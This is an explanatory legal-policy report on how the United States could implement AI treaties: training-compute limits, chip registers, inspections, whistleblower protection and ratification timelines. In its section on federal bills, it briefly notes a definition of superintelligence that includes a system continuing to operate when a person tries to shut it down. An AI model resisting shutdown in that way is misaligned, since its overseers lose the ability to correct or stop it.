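Many of the treaty's articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Council of Europe (2024) writes in its explanatory report that a party may rely on laws it already has. Administrative measures, non-binding guidance and agreements with industry can also be enough. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it would support an American claim that ratification needs no new law.

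Existing law seems sufficient to carry out most of the treaty, though this is an inference from the text and not an official finding. Federal laws on civil rights, consumer protection and privacy already apply when a company or agency uses AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems, monitor them and offer a way to appeal decisions made with them. For private companies, the United States could choose "other appropriate measures" and point to its existing laws. A President who took this view might join by executive agreement, as the United States did with the Minamata Convention on mercury.

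Article 26 is harder to satisfy with existing law. It requires each party to have one or more oversight bodies that work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. No single federal office has this job. The United States could name the inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, but President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, so other parties might doubt their independence. Congress could meet the requirement with a short statute giving one office the task, staff and money.

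The convention also applies to state and local authorities, such as a county that uses AI to screen welfare claims. If the United States ratified without taking account of this, it could repeat the mistake it made with local police and consular notification. It could avoid this by using Article 33, which lets a federal country make a reservation limiting its obligations to what its division of powers allows. The country must then inform its states of the provisions that fall to them and encourage them to act, but it does not have to compel them. The Trump administration might find it awkward to encourage states to act, since the President ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

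Another weakness of relying on administrative measures is that a President can withdraw them. If a later administration cancelled the 2025 memorandum and did not replace it, the United States could breach the convention without any vote in Congress.

### The draft agreement and three existing laws

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would govern the coalition by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would write the detailed rules and coordinate inspections, and any Council member could veto its decisions.

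Article IX of the draft requires each party to enact or amend statutes as necessary to punish forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think monitoring would rely on both existing and new powers. They mention several American laws as precedents but do not match each duty to a law. The comparison below is therefore this report's own analysis of the wording of the draft and the statutes, and a court could disagree with parts of it.

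Three existing laws come closest to what an AI treaty would need. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. But the act gives the department little power over an American company that trains a model in the United States with American staff.

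The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defense orders ahead of other business, allocate scarce materials and collect information from industry. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to make companies report AI training runs above 10^26 operations and very large computing clusters. Critics objected that a law for obtaining military supplies did not authorize general oversight of an industry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on that objection. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

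The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the usual basis for sanctions. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he may block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the act does not authorize tariffs, so a President who extended it to domestic AI training would be taking a considerable risk.

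### Limits on training

Article IV of the draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It also bans further training above 10^23 operations for models that already exist when the agreement starts. These limits are low. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many.

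None of the three laws clearly allows the government to impose such a ban. Export controls could stop an American company from sending a forbidden model abroad or training it with foreign engineers, but not from training it at home. Emergency powers are poorly suited to a ban because the threat would come partly from American companies. The best argument for using an existing law would rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President allocate materials and facilities. The President might claim that this power allows him to assign AI chips to permitted uses and deny them to large training runs.

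That argument has two serious problems. First, the act limits the President's control over the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to national defense, and its purpose is to get things made. Second, a court could strike down the ban under *West Virginia v. EPA* because Congress has not clearly authorized it. Even if the ban survived, the maximum criminal penalty for violating an allocation order is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which would not deter a company that had spent billions of dollars on a model. Congress would have to enact the ban itself and set penalties large enough to deter such a company.

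A developer would need approval to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. It would have to submit all its training code, describe its data and provide access to it, and estimate the total computation before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

Biden's order is the nearest precedent, but it only required companies to report, and its threshold was 10,000 times higher. A set of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in roughly a week. A licensing system with a threshold of 10^22 operations would therefore cover universities and small companies as well as the largest developers. No existing law creates such a system, so Congress would have to pass a statute that names a licensing agency, sets the grounds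 for refusal, and lets applicants appeal to a court.

Congress should also expressly allow officials to pass a company's code to the technical body, because the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The chemical weapons Act's rules on confidential information offer a model.

China's power to refuse approval raises a constitutional question. If an American company legally needed a Chinese inspector's signature to do its work, it could argue that Congress had handed government power to a foreign official. The government could answer that Congress has long made domestic rules depend on events abroad, such as another country's tariffs. Congress would reduce the risk of a court striking down the statute by giving the final decision to an American agency. But if that agency approved a run over China's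 objection, the United States would breach the agreement.

### Registering and moving chips

The draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a facility that the government has declared to the technical body. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

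The Defense Production Act is more useful here than for the training ban, because it expressly allows the President to demand reports and inspect records. Biden's order used it to find clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, more than 6,000 times the draft's limit. A President could try to lower the threshold and ask for serial numbers, but he would have to show that he needed the information to administer the act. That might be difficult if he really wanted it for a treaty register. Export records would help trace chips sold abroad, and Scher and colleagues suggest that manufacturers' sales records could help find the rest.

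However, existing law does not let officials stop an American company from keeping ordinary commercial chips in its own building, or require it to get an international body's approval before moving them to another state. Congress would have to pass a new statute to authorize both.

Congress might also have to provide money. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could consolidate its chips by taking them and compensating the owners. The Defense Production Act no longer includes the power to requisition property that it had in 1950, so officials would need a new one. Compensation could cost less than it first appears, because the draft lets owners keep their chips and large data centers could stay where they are if they accepted monitoring. Owners of small clusters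 could send their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely. They could still argue that a forced move was a taking, and Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by setting out a compensation procedure in the statute.

Congress would also have to appropriate money for the technical body. Under the draft, the members of the Executive Council pay for the body's regular budget, so at first the United States and China would share the whole cost.

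### Restricting research

Article VIII would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict training methods that evade monitoring and the design of more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Parties could not assist banned research by funding, teaching or publishing it.

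In many cases, the government would not need a new law to stop funding research. In 2014, the Obama administration paused federal funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. But companies pay for much of the most advanced AI research themselves.

Export controls would cover some private work, since a company may need a license before it shares controlled technology with a foreign employee. But the current regulations generally exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish, which make up much of what the draft would restrict. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret and stop the inventor from disclosing the invention, but a researcher can avoid that law by not applying for a patent.

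Scher and colleagues find a closer precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private person, produced it. The Supreme Court has never fully tested how the Act applies to private speech. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after others published similar information.

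A new statute could create an agency, define the banned research and set penalties, but it could not remove the First Amendment problem. A treaty cannot authorize Congress to violate the Constitution, and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected speech. A ban on certain training experiments would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing or teaching mathematics. The statute would also have to be precise, because people must be able to understand what a criminal law forbids. A researcher could reasonably object that no one knows which ideas "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence. Publishing a specific list of banned methods would help, although rivals might learn from it which methods work.

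### Admitting inspectors

If the Executive Council called for a challenge inspection, a party would have to give inspectors access to the suspected site within 24 hours. Each party could face at most 20 such inspections a year and would help choose the inspectors. Parties would also have to allow continuous monitoring of their declared data centers. This could include resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use.

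The government could open its own data centers to foreign inspectors without a statute. Existing laws let American officials inspect some private premises and records to enforce export controls or the Defense Production Act, but they do not give foreign inspectors a right to enter private data centers. Existing law could even obstruct inspections, since showing a Chinese inspector an advanced chip design might be a deemed export. The Commerce Department could fix this by regulation, as it has for inspections by the IAEA and the OPCW.

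Congress would have to provide a warrant procedure for owners who refuse entry, and could model it on the one in the chemical weapons Act. A judge would have to be available at short notice, because 24 hours leaves little time to argue in court. For continuous monitoring, a license would be more practical than repeated warrants. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Congress could similarly make inspection a condition of a license to run a large data center.

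Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft requires the consensus of the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, so the United States could lawfully block an inspection of its own territory by voting against it. A President would not need the disputed power in the chemical weapons Act to refuse inspections on national security grounds. But China could also block inspections, which would make the 24-hour rule much less useful to the United States.

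### Protecting whistleblowers

Article X would protect employees, contractors, officials and others who report violations to the coalition or to any party. Employers could not punish them, and a nondisclosure agreement that prohibited such a report would be void. Parties would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

None of the three economic laws helps here. A 2016 law on trade secrets protects people who report a suspected crime or other violation in confidence to a lawyer or to federal, state or local officials. If Congress banned large training runs, that law would cover an engineer who told the Justice Department about an illegal one, but not if she told the technical body or a Chinese official. It also would not stop her employer from firing her. Federal laws against retaliation cover particular industries and subjects, and none covers AI companies in general.

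Congress would need to void the contracts, forbid retaliation and give employees a way to enforce their rights. It would also have to decide how to handle classified work, because an employee at a secret military laboratory could commit a serious crime by telling a foreign government about an undeclared cluster, even though the draft protects her. Congress might allow such reports only through a cleared American official, but the draft does not contain that limit. Asylum would probably need legislation as well, because reporting an AI violation does not by itself qualify someone under current law.

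### Limits that change after ratification

A statute that simply copied the draft's numbers would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, below the level at which the draft requires any approval. The research ban is meant to slow this trend, but the draft assumes that some progress would continue.

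The technical body could therefore propose new limits. In an emergency, its Director-General could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Congress could rarely pass a new act in 30 days, so the implementing statute would have to let an agency adopt the change.

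*NRDC v. EPA*, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington in August 2006, shows why the statute could not simply make the technical body's decisions binding. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries had to stop producing it by 2005, except for critical uses that the parties approved. In 2004 the parties agreed that the United States could use about 8,900 metric tons in 2005, including up to about 7,700 from new production or imports. The Environmental Protection Agency wrote a rule that followed those figures.

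The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that the parties' decisions required the agency to allow less new production and make users draw more on existing stocks. The group said those decisions had become part of American law because the Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only "to the extent consistent with" the protocol.

The court disagreed. It reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The court avoided that constitutional problem by reading the act as referring to the protocol itself and treating the later decisions as political commitments between governments. It left open whether Congress could give such decisions legal force, but made clear that a statute doing so would invite a challenge.

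An AI statute that barred anyone from exceeding the limit set by the Coalition Technical Body would have the same weakness. It would be safer for Congress to set the first limits in the statute and direct an American agency to revise them under a standard Congress wrote, such as preventing the development of superintelligence. The agency could consider the technical body's decision, but it would issue the domestic rule itself, and companies could challenge that rule in an American court. The Supreme Court has long allowed such delegation if Congress provides an "intelligible principle", and in 2025 it declined to tighten that test in a case on telephone subsidies.

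Drug law contains both parts of such a system. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the Attorney General must control a drug when certain older treaties require it, without making the usual findings about its dangers. A United Nations commission can add drugs to the treaty lists, but an American official chooses the domestic category and issues the order. Congress later let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), even though people could go to prison for violating the temporary order. An AI agency could use a similar power during the 30 days of an emergency change.

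Congress can also make the opposite mistake and tie an agency too closely to the original treaty. It did this in October 1998, in the same spending law that contained the chemical weapons statute. The law required the Environmental Protection Agency to phase out methyl bromide no faster than the Montreal Protocol required as of October 21, 1998. If the parties had later agreed on an earlier phaseout date, the agency could not have adopted it without a new act of Congress.

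If the agency was not ready to adopt a lower threshold, the United States could use its veto to block the change and avoid a breach. The agreement could then change only as fast as American rulemaking allowed, and China could use its own veto in the same way.

Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend the agreement by consensus, so an American representative could accept new duties without the Senate's consent. Senators would probably object. When the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the President to submit any amendment as a treaty, and it could attach the same condition here.

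### Federal AI bills at the end of 2026

Congress had many AI bills before it in the autumn of 2026, but none would carry out an agreement like this one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey dated 18 November, described the main ones as proposals for the next Congress to take up. Democrats had won majorities in Congress in that month's elections, while the White House remained Republican. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will expire.

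The FRONTIER Act has the clearest support from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June 2026, and it had 11 cosponsors by November. It would require developers of the most advanced models to assess the models' safety, submit to independent audits and report incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Under that power, the government could stop a particular training run only after finding a danger, whereas the draft agreement bans every run above a fixed size.

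The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is much closer to the draft's purpose. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place to protect the public. The bill defines superintelligence partly by what a system can do, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to operate when a person tries to shut it down. Before training, an agency would find those abilities harder to check than a limit on computation, so the statute for a treaty would probably need both a capability test and a computation limit.

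Other members had narrower plans. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Representative Ro Khanna was reportedly preparing a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards were in place. The bill would also impose criminal penalties on company employees who deployed unauthorized systems or disabled safeguards.

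Two bills from 2025 would supply parts of the system that these leave out. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an Energy Department program to evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code and other material on request before they could release a model. Senator Charles Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar companies from punishing employees who report AI dangers or violations to the government, and from using contracts to remove that protection.

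The table matches these bills to the duties in the draft. The matches are again this report's analysis, and the sponsors did not write the bills to carry out a treaty.

| Duty in the draft | Closest proposal | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above 10^24 operations | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A lasting limit, since the pause ends once a federal agency is in place |
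| Approval above 10^22 | Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation program | Smaller models, and approval before training begins |
| Register and consolidation of chips | None of these bills | The whole system |
| Research bans with penalties | Khanna's planned bill | Bans on publishing, teaching and chip design |
| Inspector access within 24 hours | Audits under the FRONTIER Act | Foreign inspectors and challenge inspections |
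| Whistleblower protection | Grassley's bill | Reports to the coalition or other countries |

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were also discussing a broader bargain with a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would give the department information and some leverage over companies, but a company could meet this duty and still train a model far above the draft's limit.

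Crowell & Moring thought Congress might restrict exports of AI chips before the end of the year. Such a law could help with the draft's controls on sales to countries outside the agreement. It would add little to the government's power over chips inside the United States, where the gap in existing law is largest.

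## How long an AI treaty would take to bring into force in the United States

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding treaty on AI so far, and two years after it opened for signature it was still not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May.

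The European Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts toward the five required but not toward the three that must come from members. A ratification by the United States would count the same way. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, three of them from member countries. Fifteen of the signatories are members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the next month. If the United States and three member countries all ratified on 15 January 2027, it would take effect on 1 May.

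In an article on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, the Hungarian business news site Portfolio gave two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require parliamentary votes and legal reviews, so it is harder than signing. Governments may also be wary of the conference of parties that would start work once the convention took effect. The conference would interpret the convention and monitor how countries carried it out, though it could not punish anyone.

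The European Union could ratify before the other signatories because it already had a law to rely on, the AI Act of 2024. When it ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through that act. North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, also plans to review and adjust its laws before it ratifies, according to the news site Meta.mk. In both cases the law comes before ratification, as it usually does in the United States.

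The United States had made no declaration about private companies by October, but it can still make one when it ratifies. If the President decided that existing law was enough, the American side of the process could be short, and the date the treaty took effect would depend mostly on other countries. A treaty that limited AI training would take much longer, because it would need a long statute.

### Three calendars for a stricter treaty

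The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives each party 120 days from entry into force to submit its register of AI chips, so the deadline depends on how negotiators define that date. If a treaty has no rule for when it enters into force, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties brings it into force as soon as all the negotiating countries have consented to be bound. The last country to ratify would then have no time to prepare before the treaty took effect.

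Suppose a treaty with the draft's main duties binds the United States on the day the President ratifies it, and China is ready by then. The American statute bans the largest training runs directly, and the ban starts when the statute passes or the treaty takes effect, whichever is later. Licenses for smaller runs and the chip register must wait until an agency has written rules. The calendars below are based on the delays in past cases and are illustrations, not forecasts.

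If the President ratifies at once, as Clinton did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty binds the United States in the same month the Senate consents. The register is due in month 4. At the pace of the chemical treaty, Congress passes the statute in month 18, the agency issues its rules in month 32, and the government has the register ready in month 36, which is 32 months late. For the first year and a half, an American company could lawfully train a model of any size even though the treaty required the government to forbid it.

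The other parties to the chemical treaty tolerated late paperwork, but China might not tolerate a missing statute under an AI treaty. The ban on large training runs would be the central promise of the agreement, so China could call the lack of a statute a material breach and suspend its own duties.

If the President waits for both the statute and the rules, as with the Additional Protocol, Congress passes the statute in month 33 and the agency issues its rules in month 55. The treaty takes effect in month 57, nearly five years after the Senate's vote, and the register is due in month 61. The United States is never in breach, but until month 57 no treaty limits training in either country. Congress could limit training in the United States sooner by applying the ban as soon as the statute passed, but American companies would then face limits for two years before the treaty imposed any on their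 Chinese competitors.

The quickest of the three timelines follows the Marrakesh Treaty, which moved through Congress together with its statute. On this timeline, the statute passes in month 3 and the President ratifies in month 7. However, an AI statute would require an agency to build a licensing system, which the Marrakesh copyright statute did not. The chemical weapons rules came out 14 months after their statute passed, and the government needed about four more months to collect the data. At that speed, the AI rules would appear in month 17 and the register would be ready in month 21. If the President ratified in month 7, the register would be due in month 11 and would be 10 months late. The President could avoid this breach by waiting until month 17 to ratify, which would make the register due in month 21.

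| Months after the Senate's consent | Ratify first | Wait for statute and rules | Prepare together, ratify early | Prepare together, wait for rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute passes | 18 | 33 | 3 | 3 |
| Treaty binds the United States | 0 | 57 | 7 | 17 |
| Companies must stop the largest training runs | 18 | 57 | 7 | 17 |
| Agency rules on licenses and chips | 32 | 55 | 17 | 17 |
| Chip register due | 4 | 61 | 11 | 21 |
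| Chip register ready | 36 | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| Longest breach | 32 | None | 10 | None |

The seven months that the Marrakesh Treaty took are probably too few for a treaty that regulates an industry, and 17 months is a better estimate of what could be achieved with careful preparation. Even that estimate depends on the President's party, the opposition and the companies settling most of their differences before the Senate votes.

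These timelines leave out the negotiations and the Senate's review. The Senate had the Chemical Weapons Convention for 41 months before voting on it, and the Marrakesh Treaty for 28.

An AI treaty could also move faster than any of these cases. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress took 45 days to pass the Patriot Act, a long and complicated law. A serious AI accident might create the same urgency, although a bill written that quickly would be more likely to contain mistakes about which chips or training runs it covered.

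### Comparison with the pace of AI

Companies can build AI training facilities in less time than most of these calendars allow for ratification. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a July workshop paper, cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data center, which would use roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, would take 12 months.

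Finke used these figures to decide how much notice a country should give before leaving an agreement. He recommended four months, so that if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up and started to build, the members would have time to respond before it finished. About 72 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. Under such a clause, the United States could leave the agreement four months after giving notice, even though joining might have taken almost five years.

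The same figures matter before a treaty takes effect. A company that expected a ban in month 17 would have time, and a strong commercial reason, to build a data center and finish a large training run first. The government might not have to stop the company under the narrow reading of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention.

AI systems are also improving quickly, though the rate is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates show slower growth. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

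If task length doubled every four months, it would grow about three times in seven months, 19 times in 17 months and nearly 20,000 times in 57 months. The last figure is too uncertain to rely on. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks, and the strongest models had already reached that limit by the spring of 2026. In March it also corrected an assumption that had raised some recent results by up to a fifth. Its tasks come mostly from software work, and a model that succeeds half the time may still be of little use in an office. Even if progress slowed sharply, the models in use when a treaty took effect could be very different from those the negotiators had studied.

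Fixed limits on computation would also become less strict while Congress worked, because algorithms keep improving. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^24 operations with about 2 × 10^23 after 17 months. That would still require a license under the draft, but by month 57 the developer would not need one. A treaty signed with the draft's numbers could be out of date when it enters into force. Negotiators could guard against this by having the parties review the limits shortly before then, as long as the American statute let an agency adopt the new ones.

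### What the drafters could do

The negotiators could save the most time by writing a model bill and attaching it to the treaty. The administration could then send the American version to Congress the same day the President sent the treaty to the Senate, so both chambers could work on it before the Senate voted. The statute for the chemical treaty became law 18 months before the planned declarations. At that pace, the United States could have declared its chemical plants on time if Congress had passed the statute within 23 months of the Senate receiving the treaty.

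A model bill would not bind Congress, and the American version would need its own rules on warrants, free speech and compensation. But writing one would force negotiators to notice if the treaty created a duty that no agency could carry out. Companies could also object to the wording while governments could still change the treaty.

Congress can speed up the agencies by setting deadlines. The 2020 statute on hydrofluorocarbons gave the Environmental Protection Agency 270 days to write its main rule, and the agency finished on the last day. If an AI agency wrote its rules as quickly, they would be ready in month 12 instead of month 17. A new agency would find this harder than an established one with experienced staff.

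An agreement between two countries could enter into force after a joint notice that both were ready, as the trade agreement with South Korea did. The treaty should define readiness, because a government might say "we have completed our procedures" when its legislature had only voted. A useful definition would require a statute in force, published rules and a complete count of the country's chips. To discourage stalling, the treaty could set a date, perhaps 18 months after signature, when the two governments must meet and explain what is missing. That would make the delay public, though it would not force Congress to act.

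The treaty could also begin with the duties that need the least new law. In the first month, each government could report the chips it owned and limit its own training runs. Private companies could report their chips next. Licenses and inspections could follow once the rules existed. The research bans could come last because they raise the hardest constitutional questions in the United States. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their full agreement in stages.

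Chip reporting is a sensible first duty for private companies. The Defense Production Act already gives the President some power to demand the information, and reporting does not require companies to stop anything. The other duties also depend on it, since inspectors cannot check how a country uses its chips without knowing where they are. In the third calendar, moving the register's deadline from 120 days after entry into force to 14 months would eliminate the 10-month delay without postponing the treaty. But companies would have 10 more months to move or hide chips before anyone counted them. Negotiators could reduce that risk by requiring chip makers to keep their sales records from the day of signature, if each country had the legal power to order it.

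### Which country would have to legislate first

International law would not require the United States or China to pass its implementing law before ratifying an agreement between them. The American process would probably take longer. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, including those that conflict with existing Chinese law. It usually meets every two months, and it does not defy the Communist Party's leaders. China's cabinet can also issue regulations without a legislative vote.

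China used both powers for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The cabinet issued rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, and the Standing Committee approved the treaty a year later. China deposited its instrument of ratification on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. By then China already had rules for its chemical industry, but the United States did not have them for another 32 months.

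Even if China could prepare in a year, it would have little reason to restrain its companies while Congress debated. Finke estimates that the United States leads China in AI by around seven months. Chinese officials could suspect that the United States was using a slow ratification to extend its lead.

American lawmakers disagree about whether to limit AI at home before reaching a deal with China. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told a conference in September that domestic limits would "show China that we're serious about getting to a deal". He argued that an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. At the same event, Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, questioned limiting American developers and expecting China to respond (MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reported both speeches). Scher and colleagues estimate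 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Casar's plan could therefore work at the start of negotiations, but the United States could lose its lead if they took years.

The United States and China could keep either country's companies from facing the treaty's limits first by each passing a law that took effect only when the treaty did. Congress could also forbid the President to complete ratification until he determined that China had made the necessary legal changes, as it did with Canada and Mexico in the 1993 trade statute.

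Each government would still have to judge whether the other's law worked. Anyone can read an American statute, and American companies would probably challenge it in open court, so Chinese officials could learn a good deal about how it worked in practice. American officials would have more trouble learning whether Chinese agencies enforced a rule against a favored company. Exchanging chip counts before the treaty took effect would help, because each government could compare the other's figures with sales records and its own intelligence while it could still refuse to proceed.

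### Talks with China and calls for a treaty

The United States and China are discussing AI, but they have not announced negotiations on a treaty. In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aims before the presidents' next meeting: sharing ways of testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

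The governments could do most of this without a statute, since officials can already take calls and describe their own tests. Requiring companies to report every serious incident, so that the government has information to share, would probably need a statute.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Senate cannot vote on an unwritten understanding, and each government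 remains free to decide what it promised.

The two countries are also still arguing over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the presidents were likely to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

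Some members of Congress want more than a dialogue. In September, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, and to consider a mutual pause in development. They also wanted technical ways to check compliance, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They argued that Congress should pass safeguards at home without waiting for a deal. Doing so would also leave less work to do after a treaty. Gold's *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (2026) reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona circulated a letter in the House urging Trump to lead an international effort to set AI rules.

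Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, both of California, proposed a bill that would direct the State Department to negotiate binding safeguards with China, including independent audits and ways to verify compliance. IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* describes other provisions, including $100 million for a federal center on AI standards and monthly reports to Congress on the talks. The bill would also remove legal barriers that keep American safety experts from holding narrow technical discussions with Chinese experts. Removing those barriers could save time even if a President ignored the instruction to negotiate, because the two countries have to agree on how to measure training and test models before they can write precise limits.

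Congress cannot start a treaty without the President, and Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A treaty would also need many Republican votes to reach two-thirds of the Senate, but all 17 senators who signed the September letter were Democrats.

Supporters could instead try to pass the domestic law first, as Congress did for the Kigali Amendment. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could supply part of that law. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and lets the head of a new AI department adjust that figure every year. The draft agreement's limit is ten times lower, but the department might be able to lower its own figure to match without another act of Congress.

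Both versions of the bill were still in committee that autumn. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Senator Bernie Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which would be harder than winning the Senate's vote on a treaty.
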